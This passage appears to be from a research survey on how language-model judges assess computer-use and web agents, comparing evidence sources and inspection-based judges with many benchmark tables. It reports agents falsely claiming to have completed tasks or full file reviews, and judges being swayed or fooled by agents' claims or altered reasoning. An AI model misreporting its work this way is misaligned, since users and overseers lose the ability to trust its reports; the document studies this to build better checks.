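| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Single call | 56% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected good work more often than they accepted bad work, while the open Qwen model did the opposite under both procedures. GPT-5.4 mini accepted bad work more often when judging in a single call, but made the two errors almost equally often when run as a coding agent.

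Models can be much stricter still when they write a test instead of reading a record of the agent's run. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote executable checkers for agents' work. Every model's checkers made more errors on valid solutions than on invalid ones. They accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. On tasks that depended on the state of an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted none of the attempts to fool them, but only 23% of the valid solutions.

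## Screenshots, page text and the agent's own account

A judge can check a requirement only if its input contains evidence about that requirement. Screenshots, page text, lists of actions and the agent's own writing each omit some evidence, and these omissions affect which errors the judge makes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A screenshot shows layout, pictures and colours as a person would see them, but not the parts of a page the agent never scrolled to or anything behind another window. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several Windows programs, a judge running on Qwen3-VL-Plus agreed closely with two annotators on 518 checkpoints within runs (kappa 0.87). The disagreements came mainly from what the screen hid. The judge wrongly passed checkpoints when the action history looked successful but another window covered the real result. It wrongly failed others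 when the right state appeared briefly and then vanished because the agent minimised or switched windows.

Page text, such as an accessibility tree, gives exact wording and includes structure that a screenshot may obscure. Dong and colleagues point out that it lacks visual relationships. It can also be incomplete. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that apps don't expose everything on the screen as text and that the extracted text can be very long. Software may then cut it to fit the model's input. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can interact with the environment, includes a warning that only the first part of a tree may be present and an instruction not to guess at the rest. Without that warning, a judge might reject a run because an item near the bottom of the page was missing.

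A list of actions records what the agent tried, which may differ from what happened. In one WorkArena run from Dong and colleagues' audit, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept displaying "No Results". The action list alone would not show that the clicks had no effect. The agent's reasoning and final message are even weaker evidence, because they are only the agent's own account of the run.

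### Screenshots against page text

Lù and colleagues compared screenshots with page text on AgentRewardBench in April 2025. They ran their single-call judge on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and changed only what they gave it from the final page. The last column of the table is calculated from precision and recall.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
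|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 18% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 17% |

The screenshot gave the best precision and the tree the best recall, partly because the judge was stricter with the screenshot. With the tree, it accepted about 23 more of the roughly 295 successes, but also about 32 more of the 811 failures.

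When the judge got both inputs, its precision and recall each fell between the values for the two inputs alone, so the advantages did not combine. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge. The figures only weakly support this, because the judge accepted about 20 more failures and 10 more successes with both inputs than with the screenshot alone, and F1 hardly changed (70.6% against 70.8%).

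The version that did not see the final page was still surprisingly accurate, accepting 74% of the successes and only 17% of the failures. Much of this judge's accuracy must therefore have come from the page addresses, actions and agent's reasoning that it receives for every step.

Lù and colleagues also tested three other judge models with each kind of page view. All three had higher recall with the tree, by 3 to 5 points. Precision with the screenshot was less than a point higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.7 points lower for GPT-4o. Even on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more precise with the screenshot. One reason may be that the decisive image is often on a page the agent has left by the end of the run, such as when it compares products by their photographs.

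The results on repetition are a clearer sign of distraction. The GPT-4o mini judge also had to report whether the agent had got stuck in a loop, which the list of actions usually reveals. It detected 59% of the repetitive runs with no view of the final page and 46% with the tree, but under 20% whenever it had the screenshot. Its reports of loops were more often correct with the screenshot (92% against 78%), so the image seems to have raised its threshold for reporting one.

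### More screenshots or larger ones

In 2024, Pan and colleagues found no benefit from showing GPT-4V more than the last screen, but judges tested in 2025 did benefit. *SEAgent* (2025) reports that average precision on AgentRewardBench rose with the number of intermediate screenshots, both for GPT-4o and for a small model trained as a judge. *ZeroGUI* (2025) measured the effect for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on human-labelled desktop runs.

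| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% |

These figures imply that the judge accepted about 50% more successful runs and about 20% more failed ones when it saw all the screenshots instead of only the last.

A model can take in only so much image data, so giving it more screenshots usually means shrinking them. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that this can hide small details that decide the verdict. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off on MobileJudgeBench with their simple baseline judge. They kept the cost roughly equal, so they used smaller screenshots when they gave the judge more of them.

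| Maximum screenshots | Size of each | Accuracy: Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 of the original | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Only 12 of the 931 runs contain more than 48 screenshots. With limits of 48 and 192, the judge received every screenshot from almost every run, so the loss of three to four points comes from the smaller size of the images, not their number. The difference between limits of 16 and 48 is under one point for both models, or at most eight runs.

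The number of screenshots matters less than these rows might suggest. With GPT-5-mini and the baseline's usual image size, cutting the limit from 48 to 8 lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 89.6%, although the lower limit left out some screens in 62% of the runs. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the eight by event, favouring moments when the agent typed something or switched apps. Accuracy was 89.3%, no better than with evenly spaced screenshots. Eight screens cover much of a phone run but little of a 100-step desktop run, and we can't tell from this experiment how much the same limit would lower accuracy there.

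A further test on the same phone runs added text to a version of the judge that saw only three screenshots, at full size.

| Added to three screenshots | Accuracy: Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Screen text | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Agent's reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 84.1% | 89.9% |

Screen text alone changed the judges' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, or three or four runs. GPT-5-mini did slightly better with up to 48 small screenshots and no text than with all the inputs together, which was its next-best setup.

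### The last screen and the final state

The last screenshot may not show the final state of the device, as when the phone agent created a subfolder and then moved to another screen. Wang and colleagues found that relying on the last screenshot was the most common cause of the wrong rejections shared by GPT-5-mini judges, but caused only one of the seven shared by Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges.

In another of their tasks, the agent had to add a link to a profile, change the gender setting and make the account private. Brief pop-up messages in earlier screenshots confirmed the link and the gender change, so a judge would need those screenshots, not just the last one, to verify them. But no screenshot showed the account set to private, so even a judge given every screenshot could not confirm the whole task, though the annotators had labelled the run a success.

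The judge's prompt can make such errors more or less likely. Under ZeroGUI's prompt, the judge must fail a run if the task was complete at some point but not in the final state, which the prompt defines as the last screenshot. Under Wang and colleagues' baseline prompt, the agent may finish partway through, and later actions count against it only if they undo the result. ZeroGUI's rule correctly fails an agent that undoes its own work, but applied literally, it would also fail the agent that made the folder.

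### Judging without screenshots

In their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues tested how removing screenshots affects newer judge models. When they removed the screenshots from the 150 runs but kept the agents' reasoning and actions, 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude Sonnet's changed.

Without the screenshots, the models did worse mainly on runs in which a script had rejected correct work. GPT-5.5 identified 14 of these with the screenshots and 8 without them, while Claude's count fell from 10 to 6. Agreement between the two models also fell, from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60. Both models apparently needed to see the result before they would overrule the recorded failure. Every run in the audit was a recorded failure, so the test can't show whether screenshots also help judges catch failures that a script has accepted.

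Images matter less for some other questions. *RiOSWorld* (2025) used a judge to decide whether agents intended to carry out risky tasks, and its verdicts were much the same with and without screenshots, except in office software and account tasks. An agent's intentions often appear in what it writes and types, while the screen is more likely to show whether it got the result.

### Why a claim of success is weak evidence

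In one AgentRewardBench run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and stated in its reasoning that this was the requested item. The judge had no screenshots, so it could not check the layout. It repeated the agent's claim and marked the run as successful.

In a WorkArena++ run, the user wanted a list filtered by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although the list was still unfiltered. Here too, the judge's reasoning repeated the agent's false claim.

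The product example shows why the agent's own account is poor evidence. An agent that misreads a page will click the wrong item and describe it as the right one. Both errors come from the same misreading, so the description can't serve as an independent check on the click.

How much a claim is worth depends on how often the agent makes it after failing. Suppose an agent claims success in every successful run and in a share *c* of failed runs. Believing every claim is then like using a judge with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of *c*. For an agent with a true success rate of *s*, the precision formula gives the share of claims that are true:

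$$\frac{s}{s + c(1-s)}$$

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* estimated *c*, the share of failures in which an agent claims success, by searching closing messages on τ²-bench for statements that an action was complete. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If an agent succeeds half the time, its claim of success would be true 88% of the time at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected without the claim. Agents claimed success in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the result.

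Newer agents have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had read a single line found only in that file. Even so, 774 of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed in its final report to have done a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. A language model classified the reports, but it had a list of the unread files taken from the agents' tool records. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% to 96% across models. These rates may not carry over to web agents, since reviewing files differs from browsing, but they give little reason to trust a recent model's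 closing message.

Judges seem to be swayed by an agent's claims of success. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 all gave higher completion ratings to runs that ended with a confident claim of success than to runs where the agent admitted failure, regardless of the true outcome. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ZeroGUI's test, adding the agent's responses to the judge's input raised recall by 13 points but lowered precision by 9. The published figures imply that about three in four of the extra runs the judge accepted were failures. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that altering only the agent's reasoning text could sharply raise judges' false positive rates on web tasks.

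### When the agent's account helps

The agent's reasoning text helped one of Wang and colleagues' judge models, GPT-5-mini, by 1.7 points, or about 16 runs. The judge was given only three screenshots, so the text may have supplied information about the screens that were left out. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test with all the screenshots, when the reasoning would contain less new information.

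Removing the agent's writing doesn't make a judge accurate when the rest of the record lacks the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave five judge models about 200 τ²-bench runs. Some had succeeded, and the others had failed but were reported as successes by the agent. The table gives the AUROC for telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Judge model | Full conversation | Without the closing message | User requests and tool outputs only |
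|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Four of the five judges did better without the agent's closing message, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04 at this sample size, so most of the changes could be chance. The agent's claims may have misled these judges, but even without the message, all five stayed close to guessing when working out from the tool outputs whether the task was done.

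A judge given only the request and the agent's final reply can miss faults in what the agent did. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged, as when the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A judge using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was given only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

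When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the matching correct ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra evidence, and the rest came from the instruction.

The step-by-step judge had its own weakness, catching only 9 of 50 cases where the fault was an invented promise in the final reply. Mohammadi tested small models on artificial faults, so the exact rates won't apply to stronger judges. But the experiment shows that a judge can verify every action and still miss a false statement to the user.

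### Choosing what the judge sees

No experiment has compared all these inputs on one judge model. Lù and colleagues compared screenshots and text using GPT-4o mini, ZeroGUI used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Only the audit included a model as recent as GPT-5.5, and it varied only the screenshots. A result from one model may not hold for another, since reasoning text affected GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B differently.

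The best-supported choice is to give the judge screenshots from the whole run, large enough to read. SEAgent, ZeroGUI and the phone experiments all support this, with different judge models. If the screenshots from a short run exceed the input limit, leaving some out reduces accuracy less than shrinking them all until the details disappear. For long runs, designers have to decide which screenshots to keep, and some judges now select them separately for each criterion.

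The case for adding page text is weaker. It raised recall on AgentRewardBench but made almost no difference on phone tasks. It is most likely to be worth adding when exact wording matters, provided the text is complete or any cuts are marked for the judge.

It is reasonable to leave out the agent's reasoning when the judge has the full set of screens. The reasoning brought a small gain for one model that saw only three screenshots, and ZeroGUI's results suggest that an agent's commentary can add false positives that outweigh the gain in recall. Leaving out the final message is harder to justify, because in many tasks the answer to the user is part of the outcome, and a judge that never sees the message, such as WebJudge, can't check it. It is probably safest to include the message but label it as a claim to check against the screens, although none of these experiments tested that by itself.

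If an agent edits a file or database record and never reopens it, the screenshots, page text and agent's own account don't show the result, so the judge has to inspect the file or record directly.

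## Judges that inspect the environment

An agent asked to change one line in a text file might open the file in an editor, type the new line and stop. The last screenshot shows the correct text, but the editor may not have saved the change to disk. Some editors mark unsaved changes and others save automatically, so the recording alone may not show whether the task is done. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, counts only the committed end state, which for some tasks requires pressing Save, Apply or OK.

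A judge with access to the agent's machine after the run can open files and read their contents, as a scripted checker would, but a language model decides what to inspect.

### How VeriCUA checks a run

*VeriCUA*, published in October 2026, describes a judge that works on live machines and on recordings. On a live machine it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds out which apps are installed, which directories hold their data and how their databases are organised.
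2. From the instruction and this context, it writes a list of requirements and marks each as mandatory or additional. The directory it found is a place to look for the file, not a new condition for success.
3. For each mandatory requirement it writes two checks, aimed at different sources where possible. A check consists of commands that read something, such as a file, a database or the current screen, and a test of what they return.
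4. It separates observations from claims. A file's contents are an observation, while the agent's message that it saved the file is a claim. A claim can suggest where to look but cannot satisfy a requirement.
5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but the judge needs two separate checks to refute one. If every mandatory requirement is confirmed, the run is a success. If any is refuted, it is a failure. Otherwise the judge abstains.

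A screenshot can show that the new line is visible in the editor, but only stored data can confirm that the editor saved it to the text file.

In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. A judge given the final screenshot accepted the run, while VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected it. In another run, the screenshot judge wrongly rejected the agent's work, while VeriCUA confirmed from the app's playback database that the agent had built the requested playing queue.

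### Fewer false positives, but many undecided runs

*VeriCUA* compares this procedure with two simpler ones on live machines, using Gemini 3 Flash for all three. The plain judge gets only the instruction and the final screenshot, and answers in one word. The generated script is a program that the model writes for the task and runs once. The reference labels come from each benchmark's scripted checker. In the table, undecided runs count as rejections.

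| Benchmark | Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Precision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Plain judge | 15.4% | 30% | 79% | 0% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 15% | 78% | 0% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12% | 91% | 18% |
| OSWorld | Plain judge | 27.9% | 25% | 68% | 0% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 22% | 71% | 0% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 29% | 80% | 22% |
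| ScienceBoard | Plain judge | 24.8% | 40% | 43% | 0% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 28% | 51% | 0% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40% | 77% | 30% |

VeriCUA accepted about half as many failures as the plain judge on OSWorld (28 against 56 of 201) and less than a quarter as many on ScienceBoard (7 against 32 of 129). The AndroidWorld result is much weaker evidence because the difference seems to be only three runs. The other published figures imply that VeriCUA accepted three of 41 failures there and the plain judge six, although these counts don't quite match the published rates.

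In some of the remaining false positives, the agent probably did complete the task. *VeriCUA* attributes about 18 of its 28 false positives on OSWorld to errors in the benchmark's checkers. Without those 18, its false positive rate would be about 5%, but the same correction would probably lower the plain judge's rate too.

Abstaining by itself also lowers the false positive rate, because a failed run that VeriCUA leaves undecided counts as a rejection. Excluding undecided runs, the published figures imply that VeriCUA accepted about 9% of failures on AndroidWorld, 17% on OSWorld and 8% on ScienceBoard. Those rates are still well below the plain judge's, though the runs VeriCUA could decide were probably easier to judge.

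Of the 46 successful OSWorld runs that VeriCUA failed to accept, it left about 42 undecided and called only about four failures, so its failure verdicts there were right about 97% of the time. As with CUARewardBench's ensemble, undecided runs matter most when scoring a benchmark. The OSWorld agent's success rate was 44% according to the scripts, but it would be 39% if undecided runs counted as failures and 50% if they were left out, so people would have to label the undecided runs.

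The plain judge saw so little of each run that the table can't show how much of VeriCUA's advantage comes from inspecting the machine. VeriCUA's results on AndroidWorld with and without access to stored files and databases are a better test. When it could only read the screen, it decided 45% of the runs and accepted 58% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and accepted 88%. It accepted three failures in both cases, so the added access helped it confirm successes but did not reduce its false positives.

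VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the runs in which an agent falsely reported completion, and on every benchmark it rejected more of them than either of the other two judges did. The generated scripts did worst on ScienceBoard, where they rarely rejected such runs.

### When only the recording is left

VeriCUA can use the same procedure on a recording, but it can then search only what the recording contains. It goes through the run up to three times, looking forward for support and backward for refutations. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent completed the task, VeriCUA uses the verdict the model gave before the search, as it did on 23% of WebArena runs.

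On OSReward's human-labelled runs, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 83.7% for the best of three other judges on the same model. However, *VeriCUA* also includes results for OSReward's own single-call judge, which reached 87.0% with that model and had a higher balanced accuracy than VeriCUA (88.2% against 86.3%). VeriCUA's longer search helped only on the hard subset, where accuracy rose from 57.0% to 70.4% but balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came from being stricter on a set where most runs had failed.

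A longer search can still find errors that a single call misses. In one phone recording, a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent had chosen. The model's initial failure verdicts were also more often right when the search confirmed them. The model initially called 625 OSReward runs failures and was right on 84% of them. The search confirmed only 179 of those verdicts, but 93% of those were right.

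### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests how much judges improve when they can investigate. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office programs. On research tasks, the judge can browse the web. On the others, software replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge can inspect. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs of each judge.

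| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | – |

Tools raised the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points each. With tools, DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro did without them, but GPT-5 mini still scored lower. The gains were largest for GPT-5 mini on office tasks, at 31 points for presentations, 24 for text documents and 18 for spreadsheets.

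On database tasks, GPT-5 mini gained less than two points and reached only 67.3%. AJ-Bench kept successes and failures roughly balanced there, so a program that accepted every run would score about 67%. The low score is surprising because a query can show whether most of these tasks were completed. Even with access to the database, the model evidently often ran the wrong queries or drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

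Allowing judges more interactions with the environment improved their scores more reliably than increasing their reasoning effort. DeepSeek's scores rose as the limit on interactions increased from 1 to 32. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4% with low reasoning effort, 76.0% with medium and 73.8% with high.

### Judges that operate the application

VeriCUA only reads the machine's state, while other judges open apps and navigate through them as a user would. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A general model reads the task and writes a short assignment that would reveal whether the agent succeeded, and a second agent carries it out on the phone. For example, if the user asked for two photos, the second agent looks in the gallery for new ones. The general model then compares what each agent did and found, and gives a verdict.

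This design relies on tasks being easier to check than to do. On AndroidWorld, the phone agent V-Droid completed 67% of the checking assignments, in an average of six steps, and 54% of the original tasks, in an average of 15 steps. But a judge that fails to find the agent's work can wrongly conclude that it wasn't done.

The results from Dai and colleagues fit that explanation. Without any checking in the app, their judge accepted about 16% of failures and rejected 6% of successes. When the second agent received only a generic instruction to look for the relevant state, the judge accepted 6% of failures but rejected 15% of successes. With tailored assignments, structured comparison of the findings and repeated checks, both rates fell to about 5%.

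*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VAGEN, a judge that starts with the evidence that is easiest to obtain. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes. If VAGEN can't reach a verdict from these, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still can't, it runs commands on the machine or operates the interface.

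Cui and colleagues scored each judge against both OSWorld's scripts and human labels. Two annotators reviewed the runs the scripts rejected and agreed that 34 runs by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had succeeded. A check of the runs the scripts accepted found no errors. The table gives the results for that agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also serving as the judge model. The last two columns use the human labels, and the share of failures accepted is calculated from the published scores.

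| Judge | Agreement with scripts | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 78.1% | 84.7% | 24% | 11% |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 87.3% | 19% | 9% |
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 92.9% | 11% | 5% |

VAGEN's accuracy is ten points higher when measured against human judgments than against the scripts. VeriCUA's OSWorld results may therefore also understate its accuracy, because they were measured only against scripts.

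When Cui and colleagues removed all of VAGEN's tools for inspecting the machine, its agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the level of judges that only read recordings. Removing just the command-line tools lowered agreement by one point, while removing just the ability to operate the interface lowered it by almost four. Access to stored data made a large difference for VeriCUA, however, because it can only read the current screen and needs files and databases to see anything else, whereas VAGEN can open other pages, such as the settings menu.

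### Programs written to check one task

A model can also write a checking program for each task, as in the VeriCUA comparison. Running the program on each attempt then takes little compute, but the model has to guess where an application stores its data and what a correct result looks like. In that comparison, the model wrote the programs without findings from a prior inspection of the application, and on ScienceBoard some of them checked the wrong place.

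In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Veritas, a system that helps a coding agent write better checkers. The coding agent sees the task and the starting environment, but no attempts or reference solution. Veritas gives it a list of the evidence that the checker will receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. If the conversation and the database disagree, the checker uses the database, because the agent being judged can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. If the evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the checker must declare that requirement unchecked.

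The table compares checkers from Veritas with those from seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. It gives their agreement (kappa) with the official verdicts, counting a missing verdict as wrong.

| Benchmark | Best ordinary agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
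| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

On τ²-bench, an ordinary agent's checker accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. The Veritas checker rejected the run.

As in *VerifierBench*, the generated checkers are wrong mostly because they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by design. Giving the agent extra information without principles for using it made this worse. Its programs then contained more checks and rejected more correct work, and kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the ordinary agent on which Veritas is built. Agents also sometimes failed to produce a program. One ordinary agent's checkers were the most accurate on the Terminal-Bench attempts they judged, but 67 of the 189 attempts got no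 verdict.

Testing the programs on real runs can expose such mistakes before anyone relies on them. For *OpenComputer*, an agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks in each desktop application, and both the generated checkers and a language model judge assessed the runs. When the two disagreed because of a fault in the checker, the system repaired the checker and reran it on the saved result. The trials exposed checker errors in 76 of 450 runs, and the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

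*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead runs its checks after the agent has finished and reports them with its verdict and any points it could not resolve. In one case, a benchmark had accepted a program that violated the task's stated acceptance condition. The judge kept a counterexample that anyone who doubted the verdict could run.

### What a judge can reach and what it can disturb

These results come from machines that researchers control. On the emulated AndroidWorld phones, VeriCUA could read every data store that the official checkers read. A judge checking a real purchase can't query the shop's database. At best, it can open the order history with the user's login. AJ-Bench left out shopping and travel tasks because prices and pages change too quickly, so its results don't cover some of the most common uses of web agents.

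The state of a machine can also change between the end of the run and the check. VeriCUA saves a snapshot of the phone and can restore it in about 15 seconds. AJ-Bench replays the agent's actions, which works only if the same actions lead to the same result, so it leaves out office tasks that did not end in the same state each time. Neither method can undo changes on a live website, such as a flight selling out after the run.

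A check can change the result it is meant to measure. After an agent stops, *OpenComputer*'s software tries to save the open file in applications where saving matters, then runs the checkers. If that happened in the opening example, an agent that forgot to save would pass. Saving first may be reasonable when the aim is to test editing, but the check then can't show whether the agent itself left the user with a saved file.

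Judges that operate the interface also risk changing what they are checking with every tap. Dai and colleagues prompt the judge to disregard anything the checking agent caused, such as an accidental save, but this works only if the model identifies those changes. *VeriCUA* is stricter. Its judge can only choose from a fixed list of reading commands, and software compares the stored data before and after the checks. It also reads the clipboard last, because reading it disturbs the screen.

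Inspection takes more resources than a single model call, though the amounts are modest for short tasks. ProRe cost about 6 cents per run, while judges that read the recording cost 1 to 2 cents. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and took 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated script. Searching a recording used far more tokens, at least 345,000 per OSReward run.

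Finally, the end state often can't show how the agent did the work. VeriCUA's prompts are deliberately limited to the result. That suits a request to edit a file, but not an instruction to check a particular bank account before reporting a total, because the agent could report the right total without opening the account.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 100 runs by a personal assistant, with 2,586 human-labelled requirements. About 30% were unmet, and F1 here measures how well each judge identified the unmet requirements. All of the judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

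| Judge | Evidence | F1: all requirements | F1: requirements about method | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's response | 0.65 | 0.77 | $76 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | $388 |
| SAURON | Final state and record of the run | 0.96 | 0.97 | $298 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and record of the run | 0.52 | 0.82 | $235 |

SAURON, which Sanayei and colleagues built, had its largest lead over Gandalf on requirements about method. In one run, the agent's saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but according to the record, the account data added up to $1,832.48. The error became visible only when the two were compared.

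The four judges differ in more than their evidence, so the table doesn't show how much the record alone helps. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the same two sources as SAURON but did worst overall. One difference is that SAURON separately checks each claim against the file or log entry it cites before counting the claim towards a verdict.

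## Better procedures or better models

SAURON and Agent-as-a-Judge ran on the same model with access to the same evidence, so most of the gap between their scores must come from how each judge worked. Rosset and colleagues similarly attribute the Universal Verifier's low false positive rate on web tasks to its design rather than its judge model. On phone tasks, however, Wang and colleagues found that a single call with a plain prompt did about as well as more elaborate methods, and that among the better methods, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Each team designed the judge that did best in its own tests.

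### How the Universal Verifier judges a run

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. It judges a run in eight steps:

1. A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes the rubric. It checks whether any criterion depends on another and marks those that apply only under certain conditions.
2. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text, without screenshots.
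3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
4. For each criterion, it keeps the most relevant screenshots and writes down what they show.
5. It uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
6. It scores the rubric again with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A difference from the first score can reveal an invented claim.
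7. It looks for side effects that the user didn't request and the rubric didn't anticipate.
8. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The last three steps can run several times, with a majority vote on the outcome.

Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion keeps evidence from different parts of a run. In the face wash task, the screenshots most relevant to the magazine's recommendation came from the middle of the run, and the one most relevant to the purchase came from the end. The verifier also detected that the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". In another run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

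This takes many more model calls than the older designs. One run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, most of which could run in parallel, while WebVoyager's judge needs only one call.

### Invented criteria and repeated penalties

Early versions of the rubric often included criteria the user had never asked for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by any of the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, the same work earned 5 of 6 points, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold for process success.

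A rubric can also penalise one mistake several times. In another task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name, but it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. A rubric might take off points for that choice and again for the resulting net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points only for the choice. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer, so this rule mainly prevents repeated deductions from the process score.

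Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote a rubric and scored the agent against it in one call, it tended to write criteria the agent had already met. Andrade and colleagues' two-step remedy for agreement bias addresses the same problem.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design alone produced about half of the gain in kappa during development. They call this estimate anecdotal, since it comes from the order in which one person made changes, and the value of each change may depend on what was already in place. Removing the rubric from the finished judge would be a better test.

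### Newer models in older judges

Rosset and colleagues tested whether their judge's advantage came from its model by running the two older judges on the same model, GPT-5.2. The table compares the results with those from the older judges' original models. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Judge model | 140 runs: failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy | 106 runs: failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
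|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 65.5% | 60% | 12% | 64.0% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73.0% | 28% | 18% | 77.0% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 72.5% | 40% | 12% | 74.0% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 68.0% | 26% | 29% | 72.5% |
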